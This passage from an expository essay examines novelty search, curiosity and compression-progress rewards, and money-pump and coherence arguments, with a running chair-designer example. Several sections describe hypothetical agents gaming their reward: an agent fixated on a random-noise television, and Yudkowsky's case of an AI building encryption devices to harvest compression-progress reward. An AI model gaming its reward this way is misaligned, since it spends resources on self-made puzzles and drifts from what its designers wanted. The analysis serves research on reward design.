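Other runs in the same paper show that the results depended heavily on the set-up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and scoring by closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Without those walls, a robot could end up somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction across the empty space outside. When they described each robot's behaviour only by its closeness to the goal, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The novelty score contains no information about the goal,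 but the walls and describing behaviour by final position both made the goal easier to find. The objective "interesting new chairs" sets no similar limits, so a program could fill its archive with chairs that differ only in width.

### What the search converges to

The numbers above measure novelty search against a goal that was not part of its objective. To find out how the method itself behaves, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, built a model of it and checked the model on a classical experiment. They argue that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space.

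Novelty search differs from drawing chairs at random. Suppose the program stores each chair as a list of instructions, and 99 lists in 100 produce a seat of ordinary height. Picking lists at random would yield ordinary seats almost every time. Novelty search gives low scores to seats whose heights are close to those of many others, so very high and very low seats become more common until all heights appear about equally often. The program can't sample heights directly because it can only change the instructions and measure the resulting seat.

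Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a method with an archive should do better than uniform random search. They describe the 2019 result as a claim about the space of parameters, which would correspond to the lists of instructions, but the 2019 claim is about behaviours. Their objection still has some force, because a search with an archive can avoid the gaps and clusters that random sampling leaves.

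The score can also select for a trait that nobody wrote into it. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that novelty search favours candidates that move around a lot in the behaviour space, even when that space is bounded. For the chair designer, this could mean instructions in which a small change produces a very different chair. The program would then have acquired a tendency to change, rather than the tendency to draw unusual chairs that the scoring rule alone would suggest.

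### Search without an objective

Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search moves towards what is new "with no explicit objective", and *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* asks whether searching without one might be a better route to discovery. Yet *Abandoning Objectives* also says that the method explicitly maximises novelty, and that it solves the hard maze almost every time "when finding novel behavior is the objective". The claim that it has no objective makes most sense if "objective" means a destination fixed in advance, like the end of the maze or 20 degrees for the heating controller. Novelty search does have an objective in the sense used in decision theory, because at any moment the archive and population determine a number for every candidate. Those numbers rank all the candidates completely and transitively, although the ranking changes whenever the archive does.

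Wiegand (2020) argues in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that the objective stays fixed if we look at the archive instead of a single candidate. On this view, the goal of novelty search is an archive that covers the space and is well packed. It covers the space if every possible candidate lies within a distance ε of some member, and it is well packed if all the members are more than ε apart. Mathematicians call a set with both properties an ε-net.

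If chairs differ only in seat height, from 30 to 80 cm, an archive with seats at 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75 cm leaves no height more than 5 cm from a member. With k = 1 and a threshold of 6 cm, no further chair can enter. Novelty search has then finished, just as the heating controller has finished when the room reaches 20 degrees. A program that stops there isn't open-ended under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, which requires something new after any given time. To continue, the program would need an unbounded space, a threshold that falls over time or a longer description of chairs.

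In Wiegand's experiments, the search could stall even in an unbounded five-dimensional space. Coverage stopped improving while the archive kept growing. The program had reached the limits of its method for generating new candidates, not its objective, since no finite archive can cover an unbounded space. The paper's measure of packing is hard to interpret because it uses the largest distance between two members, while the definition of packing uses the smallest, but the stall in coverage doesn't depend on that measure.

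If the aim of novelty search is to build a good archive, it isn't very good at it. Bowman and Grindrod built an archive of 16-bit strings, accepting a new string only if it differed from every member in at least four places. The archive filled up at 478 strings, which they take to be the most that can fit. But the extended Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, contains 2,048 strings that all differ from each other in at least four places. Each string Bowman and Grindrod accepted met this rule, but together the strings used up the space inefficiently. Judging one candidate at a time is therefore a different objective from building the best archive, even when both use the same distances.

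The size of the archive also matters, although Lehman and Stanley still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when they limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest. In other settings, a novelty-based search can keep returning to earlier behaviours. Salehi (2021) proposes measures for this fault, but Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that such returns are often desirable.

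### Prediction error and the noisy television

A program that uses distances needs someone to choose the numbers that describe a chair. An alternative is to train a predictor alongside the program and use its error as the reward, so that outcomes it predicts poorly score higher.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, many of them video games, using only prediction error as the reward. The agents often got quite far in the games without being rewarded for the score. The researchers also built a maze containing a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the television present, agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually did.

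A television that shows random dots fails the novelty test of Hughes and colleagues because its prediction errors don't grow, but an agent rewarded for prediction error still gets a steady reward from watching it because the errors stay high. Suppose the reward equals the error, and each frame of random dots produces an error of 1, while a new corridor produces 4 on the first visit, then 2, 1, 1/2 and so on as the predictor learns the layout. The total reward from the corridor can never exceed 8. The total from the television passes 8 at the ninth frame and keeps growing by 1 per frame. An agent that keeps watching the television is therefore correctly maximizing its reward.

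A proposed fix is to reward learning progress, which is the reduction in error, instead of the error itself. In the corridor, the agent then gets a reward of 2 when its error drops from 4 to 2, then 1, then 1/2 as the error keeps halving. It gets no reward for watching the television, because its error there stays at 1. This gives the agent a reason to leave the television, although the reward still ends when there is nothing left to learn.

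In practice, the agent doesn't know its true average error and has to estimate it from recent frames, so a few lucky guesses about the television look like progress and a few unlucky ones look like forgetting. If the system rewards apparent gains but ignores apparent losses, pure noise produces reward again. Subtracting the losses makes the lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over time. It also stops the agent from gaining reward by forgetting the corridor and learning it again.

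### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, measures learning progress in bits. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) he describes an agent that stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to encode a history h. The reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

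r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to encode the same history, which includes the latest observation.

Suppose the chair designer has made 48 drawings and recorded the wood used in each. There are four woods, so each record takes 2 bits and the list takes 96. The program then finds that the woods repeat in the order oak, ash, pine, beech, so it can store the order in 8 bits and an instruction to repeat it in perhaps 12 more. The list shrinks from 96 bits to 20, and the reward is 76. If the woods had been chosen at random, the list would have stayed at 96 bits and the reward would have been 0. The reward would also have been 0 if the program had known the pattern from the start, because the list would have taken 20 bits throughout. Schmidhuber's formula therefore rewards only patterns that the agent has just learned to use, not pure noise or familiar patterns.

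This reward also eventually stops for the running total of coin tosses, which met the definition of Hughes and colleagues. Once a compressor has learned that the total always moves by one, it needs 1 bit for each toss and can never do better.

The rewards over a whole run add up in a revealing way. If the history starts out empty, most of the terms cancel, leaving

total reward = (bits that each observation added when it arrived) − (bits that the whole history takes at the end)

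For the 48 drawings this is 96 − 20 = 76. If the program had found the pattern after only 24 drawings, the list would have taken 48 bits by then and 20 afterwards. The later drawings would have added almost nothing, so the total reward would have been 28. The formula therefore gives a higher total to the program that took twice as long to find the pattern. Schmidhuber's design separates the part that learns from the part that chooses actions, so the agent can't simply delay learning. But it can still choose what to observe, and the best observations for its total take many bits to store when they arrive and few once it has learned their pattern.

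### Puzzles made to be solved

In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an agent could exploit this. He was responding to a talk in which Schmidhuber had recommended gains in compression as a goal for AI and expected them to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could get larger gains by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random secret key, then later reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key is revealed, and then it compresses to almost nothing.

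For example, suppose a device encrypts 10,000 zeros with a 128-bit key. When the key appears, the old compressor still treats everything as noise and needs 10,128 bits. A new compressor stores the key and a decryption rule of perhaps 200 bits, so it needs 328. The reward is 9,800 bits, or about 129 times the reward for noticing the order of the woods. The agent has learned nothing about the world except what it arranged for the device to hide. It needs the device because, if it had chosen the key itself, it could have compressed the stream from the start.

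One reply is that Schmidhuber's formula rewards this trick only once. When a second device reveals its key, the old compressor already contains the decryption rule and can use the key immediately. The old and new compressors therefore need the same number of bits, so the reward is 0. A cruder measure that counted every drop in the size of the stored data would give a reward of nearly 10,000 bits for each device. Yudkowsky's description, a gain in compression over time, fits that measure better than it fits the formula.

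This reply no longer works if the device uses a 40-bit key and never reveals it. There are about a trillion such keys, too many to try every time the compressor runs but few enough for a long search. When the agent finds the key, it adds it to the compressor, and the stream shrinks from 10,000 bits to 40. Because the compressor has changed this time, the agent gets a reward of 9,960 bits, and it can get the same reward from the next device. Unlimited computing time would remove this incentive, because a compressor that could try every key instantly would compress the stream from the start. But it would also find every other pattern instantly, so it would never make progress on anything.

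Schmidhuber's general scheme allows another reply, since it can combine compression progress with an external reward for doing something useful. If the external reward is large enough, the agent will stop making puzzles and return to useful work. But someone then has to decide how many bits of compression progress a good chair is worth, and the agent will build devices whenever they earn more reward than chairs do. The combination helps, mostly because of the external reward.

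Yudkowsky's objection is about whether the goal is worth having, and it would apply equally to an agent with coherent preferences. An agent that always ranked histories by total compression progress, and gambles by its expected value, would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms even if it filled warehouses with encrypted zeros. People also write crosswords for one another, and that isn't irrational. The problem is that the formula distinguishes a crossword from a discovery in physics only by the number of bits saved.

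### Adding a standard of quality

Another way to exclude worthless novelty is to score quality separately. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), does this by dividing the behaviour space into cells and keeping the best candidate in each. For chairs, five bands of seat height and four of seat width would make 20 cells. The program picks an occupied cell at random and copies its chair with some random changes, and the editor marks the result out of ten. The new chair goes into the cell that matches its height and width if that cell is empty or contains a chair with a lower mark. Otherwise the program discards it.

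A very low, wide chair with a mark of 3 can therefore enter the archive while a dining chair with an 8 is rejected, because someone has already drawn a dining chair that earned a 9. The low chair may still be useful as a starting point for a better one. Filling an empty cell with a 3 raises the total of all the marks in the archive by 3, while replacing an 8 with a 9 raises it by only 1. The total can't fall as long as the editor never changes a mark.

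That total gives the program a fixed ranking of archives, which novelty search lacks. Two archives with the same chairs have the same total regardless of the order in which the chairs arrived, so we can treat the total as a state-based goal. Because the grid is fixed, the ranking stays stable, but the total also has an upper limit of 200. The program reaches that limit when every cell contains a chair that scores ten, and after that no new chair can raise the total. The grid also sorts chairs only by height and width, so a chair that hangs from the ceiling would share a cell with any stool of similar size, and might lose its place to one that scored slightly higher.

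Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, use a quality filter that doesn't need a grid. Their system at Sakana AI makes new language models by merging the weights of existing ones, and describes each model by a list of the tasks it can and can't solve. To choose which models to keep, it uses Dominated Novelty Search, a 2025 method that scores each candidate by its average distance from the k nearest candidates that are better than it. The best candidate gets an infinite score.

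Suppose k = 2 and the chairs with higher marks than a given chair are at distances of 4, 8 and 30 from it. Its score is the average distance to the nearest two, (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Worse chairs nearby don't affect this score, though they would lower it in ordinary novelty search. A mediocre chair survives if the better ones are very different from it. Its score falls when someone draws a better chair nearby, so the ranking again depends on the archive, as in novelty search.

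### Learned measures of similarity

Height and width capture little of what makes a chair interesting, so many recent systems compare artefacts using embeddings instead. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text or an image, having learned to give similar lists to similar things. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ.

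In the system of Dai and colleagues, which also invents tasks for its models, embeddings only do the preliminary work. They retrieve the three earlier tasks most similar to a new one, and a language model then decides whether the new task is different enough. The score has a larger role in an art-making agent that Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultural Alien Sampler*. The agent keeps a pool of concepts, such as "rabbit" and "anime". In each round it adds a concept, has GPT-4o turn some of the pool into a prompt, and sends the prompt to an image generator. The novelty of the result is

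N = ½ × [(1 − highest text similarity) + (1 − highest image similarity)]

where each similarity is with the closest earlier output. If the closest earlier prompt has a similarity of 0.8 and the closest earlier image 0.9, then N = ½ × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. This is essentially the novelty-search score with k = 1 and a learned distance.

The agent uses the score to guide later pictures, not to select the best one. GPT-4o receives recent scores when it writes the next prompt, and the agent removes a concept from the pool if the concept fails to beat its own best score for several rounds in a row. A concept that keeps contributing to moderately novel pictures can therefore still be removed. To stay in the pool, a concept such as "rabbit" has to contribute to increasingly novel pictures, while the record of earlier pictures they must differ from keeps growing.

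A separate component chooses which concepts to add, looking for combinations that fit together but rarely occur in the work of the same artist. It ranks 256 candidate combinations for coherence and for cultural typicality, with 1 as the most coherent or most typical, and subtracts each rank from 256 to get points. The score is 0.15 times the coherence points minus 0.85 times the typicality points. A combination ranked 10th for coherence and 200th for typicality scores (0.15 × 246) − (0.85 × 56) = −10.7. A cliché that ranks first on both lists scores much lower, at −178.5. The agent thus uses two kinds of novelty, difference from its own earlier pictures and difference from the habits of human artists, and a picture could easily have one without the other.

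Artiles and colleagues compared this way of choosing concepts with choices by art students, by GPT-4o and at random. Fifty people made 5,000 comparisons of the pictures for originality, and another fifty made 5,000 for harmony. The students ranked first for originality, with the new method close behind and GPT-4o third, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. For harmony, the new method and the students did about equally well, and both beat GPT-4o and random choice.

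They also ran the agent for 200 rounds and measured how far its prompts moved from the starting point in embedding space. When GPT-4o was free to propose any concept, the agent had covered 95 per cent of its eventual distance by round 25, and it kept returning near places it had already visited. The new method moved further and returned less often, but it too had covered 95 per cent of its eventual distance by about round 100.

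## Preferences over single outputs and over whole histories

Novelty scores change with the archive, so a program that follows them can rank the same two chairs one way on Tuesday and the opposite way on Thursday. If it also drops older designs from its archive, it may spend resources cycling through the same designs.

### A cycle of three designs

Suppose a program has three chair designs, A, B and C, and displays one of them each day. It remembers only what it displayed on the last two days. Displaying a design it doesn't remember is worth 1 to the program, and displaying one it remembers is worth 0. Each morning, a trader offers to swap the current design for another, charging a fee of 0.1.

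On Monday the program displays A. On Tuesday the trader offers B. Swapping is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and keeping A is worth 0, so the program accepts. On Wednesday it swaps B for C for the same reason. By Thursday its memory holds only B and C, so A counts as new again, and the program pays to swap C for A. It now has the design it began with and is 0.3 poorer. On Friday it would pay for B again.

If the options are designs, these swaps violate Transitivity. The program prefers B to A and C to B, so it should prefer C to A, but on Thursday it pays to exchange C for A. No utility function over designs can fit all three choices. Since the program gives up 0.1 each time, the function u would have to satisfy

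u(B) − u(A) > 0.1

u(C) − u(B) > 0.1

u(A) − u(C) > 0.1

Adding the three lines gives 0 > 0.3, which is impossible.

A cyclic ranking doesn't describe the program properly either. If the trader offers C on Tuesday, B on Wednesday and A on Thursday, the program accepts those swaps too. It then prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, which reverses its earlier choice for every pair.

### Two agents that pay the same fee

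The judge described earlier, who always goes by the most striking difference between two chairs, prefers B to A, C to B and A to C every day, regardless of which chairs have been on display. Offered the same three swaps as this program, the judge also ends up with A and is 0.3 poorer, but the two agents behave differently in other situations.

One such situation is a single choice among all three designs, with no trader. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses an argument of this kind against cyclic preferences, in which the agent can't make a satisfactory choice because it always prefers some alternative to the one it picked. The judge has this problem, but on Thursday morning the novelty-seeker remembers B and C, so it picks A and has no reason to want anything else. Its scores on any given day are all 1 or 0, and a ranking based on numbers can't contain a cycle.

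The agents also differ when they know in advance what the trader will offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out that the usual three-swap pump fails against an agent with foresight. Suppose the trader leaves for good after the first refusal. The judge knows that on Thursday it would swap C for A. If it accepted C on Wednesday, it would therefore end up with A and pay two more fees, so it would rather keep B. It makes only Tuesday's swap and ends up with a chair it prefers to the original.

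To exploit agents with foresight, Gustafsson uses a version in which the trader asks for money at the start. Applied to the judge, who holds A, it works like this:

1. The trader offers to go away for 0.1.
2. If the judge refuses, the trader offers C for A, free of charge.
3. If the judge refuses that too, the trader offers B for A, also free.

The judge reasons backwards. At the last step, it would accept B because it prefers B to A. At the step before, it would take C because it prefers C to the B that would otherwise follow. So if it refuses to pay at the start, it will end up with C. It prefers A to C even after paying 0.1, so it pays to keep the chair it already had.

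The novelty-seeker would refuse to pay. If the trader makes all these offers on Tuesday morning, the program remembers only A, so keeping A is worth 0 and displaying B or C is worth 1. It prefers A to C only after it has displayed both B and C. Gustafsson's argument assumes that the trader can present the options in the order the scheme requires, and he acknowledges that someone could reject this assumption if some outcomes can't occur in that order. The trader can't offer "A again, after B and C" on Tuesday, so it is one of those outcomes.

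The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. Gustafsson notes that revising one's preferences doesn't seem irrational in itself. If we describe the novelty-seeker only by its preferences between designs, it revises them every day, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But a program whose goals changed every day would hardly have a coherent goal over the week. To show that the novelty-seeker has one, we need to find something it values that stays the same.

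### Histories as options

What stays the same is the novelty rule. We can use it to score a whole history instead of a single design:

U(h) = (number of new displays in h) − (fees paid in h)

A display is new if the same design was not on display on either of the two previous days. Here are four histories that the program could produce from Monday to Thursday:

| Designs displayed | New displays | Fees | Utility |
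|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, B, B | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| A, B, C, C | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| A, B, C, A | 4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

The program's three swaps produce the best history in the table. It paid 0.3 in total and received three new displays, which are together worth 3. Reasoning backwards from Thursday doesn't change its choices, because the program values the displays along the way as well as the last one. Each history has one fixed utility, so the program satisfies all four axioms if it ranks gambles over histories by their expected utility.

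AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the similar example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has no reason to think she was money-pumped, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. A LessWrong discussion, *A confusion about preference orderings*, distinguishes ending up with an outcome the agent likes less than staying put, which is a real loss, from reaching a state it will later pay to leave, which isn't irrational. Displaying A on Thursday is therefore not a mistake, even though the novelty-seeker will pay to replace it on Friday.

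Many ordinary goals depend on history in this way. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an essay by Richard Ngo, gives the example of writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year might not show whether the author succeeded, because records of earlier readers could be missing or false. The same is true of the chair program, since a display of A looks the same whether or not it is new.

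Defining novelty by a complete log of past displays would change the goal, although it would seem to make the goal state-based. A program whose goal was for today's design to be absent from the log could achieve it by deleting the log and displaying A forever. Under U, deleting the log gains nothing because the earlier displays still took place. Ngo's essay describes a similar case, in which a musician wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

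Defining preferences over whole histories doesn't justify every loss. Suppose the trader charges 0.1 to replace A with B before the display opens, and another 0.1 to change it back before anyone has seen B. The two swaps leave the displays unchanged and the program 0.2 poorer. A program with utility function U would refuse this deal, and it would also stop swapping if the fee rose to 1.2. So once U is fixed, the program's behaviour can still be inconsistent with it.

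### Forgetting and detachment

So far the two-day memory has been part of the goal, which is to display designs that have been off display for at least two days, much as a family might be happy to eat the same dinner again after a few days. In practice, forgetting is more often a limitation of the system. If the goal is to display designs that have never been displayed, Thursday's swap earns nothing. Stopping at C gives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and going back to A gives 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. A program that no longer has a record of Monday will still make the last swap because it wrongly classifies A as new.

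That program's preferences are consistent, but its memory is unreliable. The trader can exploit it only because he remembers Monday's display. Gustafsson excludes such cases from his argument, since he reasons that losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show irrationality.

Novelty search has the same weakness without an archive, because it then compares candidates only with the current population. If the population moves from low chairs to high chairs and no low ones remain, low chairs become novel again and the search can drift back to them. An archive makes this less likely because it keeps a record of chairs that have disappeared from the population.

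A novelty-seeker can also lose track of a promising area that it has only partly explored, and so fail to go back to it. *First return, then explore* (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, calls this problem detachment. The paper presents Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for exploring difficult environments such as video games.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each room it enters for the first time. From the entrance, a corridor on the left leads through ten rooms, and one on the right leads through three. The agent enters two rooms on the left before the game restarts at the entrance. It then explores all three rooms on the right. When the game restarts again, the first room on each side earns nothing because the agent has already entered it. An agent that looks only one room ahead has no reason to go left, even though there are eight new rooms beyond the two it has visited.

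If its utility is the total number of rooms discovered, this agent has done badly by its own standard, because it could have reached 13. It considers each choice in isolation, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent can have a consistent utility function over histories and still produce a bad history if it chooses one step at a time. Go-Explore addresses this problem by storing promising places, returning to one of them and exploring from there. The agent in the building would then walk through two unrewarded rooms to reach eight rewarded ones.

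### Any behaviour maximises some utility

Scoring histories protects the novelty-seeker from the charge of incoherence, but the same method would protect any program at all. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), explains how. Let a policy be a complete specification of what an agent would do after every possible history. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

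and add up the results over the whole run.

Suppose the chair program develops a fault. It now chooses each day's design by looking up the history so far in a long table that someone has filled with random letters. Over ten days, with the first design given, it makes nine choices. All nine match the table, so it gets 9 points. A program that departs from the table once gets 8. The faulty program therefore maximises this utility function perfectly, and it would do so whatever letters the table contained. (This assumes that all runs have the same length, because otherwise a program might gain points by departing from the table in order to run for longer.)

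Shah also explains why the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't prevent this. Most of them concern lotteries. If no chance is involved and we see only which history an agent brings about, the axioms require just transitive preferences over histories. We can always construct such preferences by ranking the history that happened above the rest.

He was responding to an AI risk argument that a highly intelligent system must look like an expected-utility maximiser and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. He replied that every system can be described as an expected-utility maximiser, so fitting that description doesn't show that a system pursues goals. He treats whether people will choose to build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

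According to Ngo, going back to preferences over states doesn't work either, because a program's past can still be used to justify its behaviour. He considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 more to return to San Francisco. If the agent's preferences are over whole trajectories of the world, it may simply like travelling in a circle. If they are over states, the agent still hasn't returned to the state in which it started, because it is older, has new memories, and may be sunburned. Similarly, when the chair program displays A again on Thursday, its records are longer than they were on Monday and the drawing may have faded a little.

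People usually ignore such differences, like leaves rustling at slightly different moments. But Ngo points out that no coherence requirement prevents an agent from caring enormously about them. He concludes that formal coherence is a poor tool for predicting behaviour, and prefers the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence are useful, though he stands by the essay's overall argument.

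The objection holds when we choose a utility function after seeing the behaviour, but it is weaker when we have to specify the options first. The random walk showed, for example, that no utility function over streams fits an agent that wants to be open-ended in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. We could make that agent coherent again by describing each option as a stream together with the process that generated it, but we would then have changed the options to save the theory. The objection shows that we need a limit on such changes.

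### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit based on what it is reasonable to care about. As Gustafsson reports it, we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two rules give different answers when outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational agent could neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Broome's rule would count them as the same outcome, which seems wrong.

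An example in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how such a limit works. Someone would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if he must choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look cyclic until we separate staying at home as a coward from staying at home for other reasons. Gustafsson accepts this distinction because it is reasonable to care about cowardice, but he would not accept one based merely on which alternative was available.

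The novelty-seeker's distinction seems just as reasonable. A daily visitor sees something different if A returns after B and C than if A has stayed on display all week, and most people would accept her preferring the first. It is much harder to think of a reason to care about the difference between two displays of A if the faulty program distinguishes them because its table happens to contain different letters for them.

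But Gustafsson also argues that some concerns about the past are irrational. An agent might refuse to be money-pumped because it dislikes paying to end up with A when it could have kept A for free. He replies that when the agent faces the last swap, it can no longer keep A for free, and caring about that lost chance is like caring about a sunk cost. Monday's display is also gone, so someone might think that caring about novelty is irrational for the same reason.

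The two cases differ because novelty depends on what has happened, not on what could have happened. The chairs a visitor saw earlier in the week affect what she gets out of Thursday's display, but the offers the program turned down do not. This defence is weaker if nobody sees the displays, because it is then less clear why Monday's chair should matter on Thursday.

Money-pump arguments can also apply to agents with memory. They rely on the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes this to mean that the agents have no memory, and calls the assumption very restrictive. That would exclude every novelty-seeker from the start. But Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so "A, after B and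 C" can be an outcome that the agent can still reach. The assumption stops missed opportunities from affecting the agent's choice, unless they change the outcome in a way that it is reasonable to care about.

Any limit of this kind needs a judgement about reasonableness that the four axioms don't supply, and Gustafsson accepts that using one departs from a purely formal decision theory. The judgement could be difficult for the chair designer. Most people would agree that a hanging chair differs from a stool in a way that matters, but few would say the same about two stools whose seats differ by a millimetre. A distance-based novelty score counts both differences.

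### A short rule and a long table

Another reply to the triviality objection is to judge a utility function by how well it predicts behaviour, rather than by how reasonable it is. We can state the novelty rule in one sentence before the program has done anything, but the utility function for the faulty program has to contain the whole table.

With three designs and a run of ten days, the program could have to choose its next display after any of 29,523 histories, counting every sequence of one to nine designs. Each choice takes about 1.58 bits to record, so an arbitrary table needs about 46,800 bits. We can't predict what the program will do after a particular history until we have read the entry for it. We also can't use the entries for three designs to predict anything about a fourth.

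The novelty rule predicts what the program will do in cases that nobody has tried. If someone adds a design D on Friday, the program will count it as new. The prediction is more surprising if someone instead removes C, leaving only A and B. Suppose the program has displayed A and then B. Its memory holds both, so it keeps B for another day to save the fee. The next morning its memory holds only B, so it pays the fee to switch back to A. The displays will therefore run A, B, B, A, A, B, B and so on, with a swap every second day. If the program instead displayed B for a week while A was available for 0.1, we would have to reject the hypothesis that it was following the rule.

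We could still invent a utility function that fitted a week of B's choices, but we would be making up a new one after seeing them. Saying that a program has a fixed utility function over histories is therefore informative, provided that we specify the function in advance and it is much shorter than a list of the program's choices.

A goal can be short to state without being sensible. The rule "Accept every offer on the 13th of the month and refuse all others" is also short and gives definite predictions. Most people would find it a strange thing to want, so Broome's limit might exclude it, but a test based on prediction would not.

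There is also a more technical limit to what simplicity can establish. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) considers how to infer what an agent wants from what it does when we don't know how rational it is. Any explanation combines a set of preferences with a way of acting on them, and different combinations can produce identical behaviour. The chair program might like new displays and choose well, or it might dislike them and consistently choose the option it likes least. Both explanations predict the same swaps, and one is hardly longer than the other. Armstrong argues in a separate post that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, even if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program.

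This doesn't undermine the predictions, since both explanations lead to the same ones. It matters more for whether the program really has novelty as a goal. Engineers who wrote the rule themselves know whether the program adds or subtracts a point for a new display. With a trained neural network, engineers may only be able to observe its behaviour, so they must also assume something about how well it pursues whatever goal it has.

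How engineers train a program can also make some of the utility functions in Shah's construction unlikely. If they score it only on where it ends up, training will tend to remove paid detours, even though we could invent a utility function that favours them. If they score it on variety, the detour through B and C earns the reward, so training would strengthen it. Whether going round in circles is a sign of poor training therefore depends on what the engineers rewarded.

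### How much a money pump proves

Even if an agent does lose money, philosophers disagree about whether its preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's central assumption is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality doesn't depend on luck, so preferences are irrational if some possible sequence of offers would exploit them, even if nobody ever makes those offers. An engineer may reasonably care more about likely losses. For a chair program, these would probably come from the cost of computing and displaying designs rather than from a trader exploiting its preferences.

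*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that could be false. It also distinguishes the claim that rational agents must satisfy the axioms from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. It mainly disputes the Completeness axiom.

Completeness is a problem for novelty. A program might have no preference between a hanging chair, which is new in shape, and a knitted chair, which is new in material, without regarding them as equally good. If it did regard them as equally good, taking 0.1 off the price of one would make the program prefer that chair, but a program that can't compare them may still have no preference after the discount. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

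A trader can try to exploit the gap. The program starts with the hanging chair and has no preference for keeping it over the knitted chair, so it may swap. It also has no preference for keeping the knitted chair over getting the hanging chair back with a fee of 0.1, so it may then pay the fee and swap back. It now has its original chair and less money. This pump is weaker than the ones above because the program's preferences allow each swap without requiring it. As Gustafsson notes, the program might decline the last swap, and then the trader has only exchanged one chair for another.

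*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the program would give up the hanging chair and then refuse to pay a fee to get it back. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never requires it to act against a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences could therefore avoid all such losses, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

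Gustafsson discusses a similar idea and replies that it can't be a requirement of rationality, because the free hanging chair is no longer available by the time of the last offer, so it wouldn't be irrational to depart from the plan. This may be true, but an engineer can still build the policy into a program, and that seems enough to keep an AI system with preferential gaps from losing money. The policy doesn't help the judge who goes by the most striking difference, because that judge's strict preferences aren't transitive. Rejecting Completeness doesn't help that judge either, because Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume it.

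To follow the policy, a novelty-seeking program has to remember the options it turned down, which an ordinary archive of the designs it produced doesn't record. It also has to know when two options are the same. On Tuesday, the program with three designs gave up A, which it could have kept without paying anything more. If the options are designs, the policy forbids it to take A back for a fee on Thursday, so it would miss a new display worth 1. If the options are histories, the program turned down only another day of A on Tuesday, and the policy allows Thursday's swap because the history A, B, C, A is better than A, A, A, A.

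## Turning the objective into a reward a system can learn from

The utility function U scores a complete history, but a program that learns by trial and error needs feedback long before the history is complete. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such programs, gives them a reward after every action. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, the program observes a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), and the next state follows with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

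r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The heating controller fits this model well. Its state is the temperature, its actions are heating and not heating, and its reward can be minus the distance from 20 degrees. If the chair program's state is the design on display and its action is the choice of the next design, then replacing the folding chair with the hanging chair earns the same reward every time, whether or not the hanging chair has been displayed before. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

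### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

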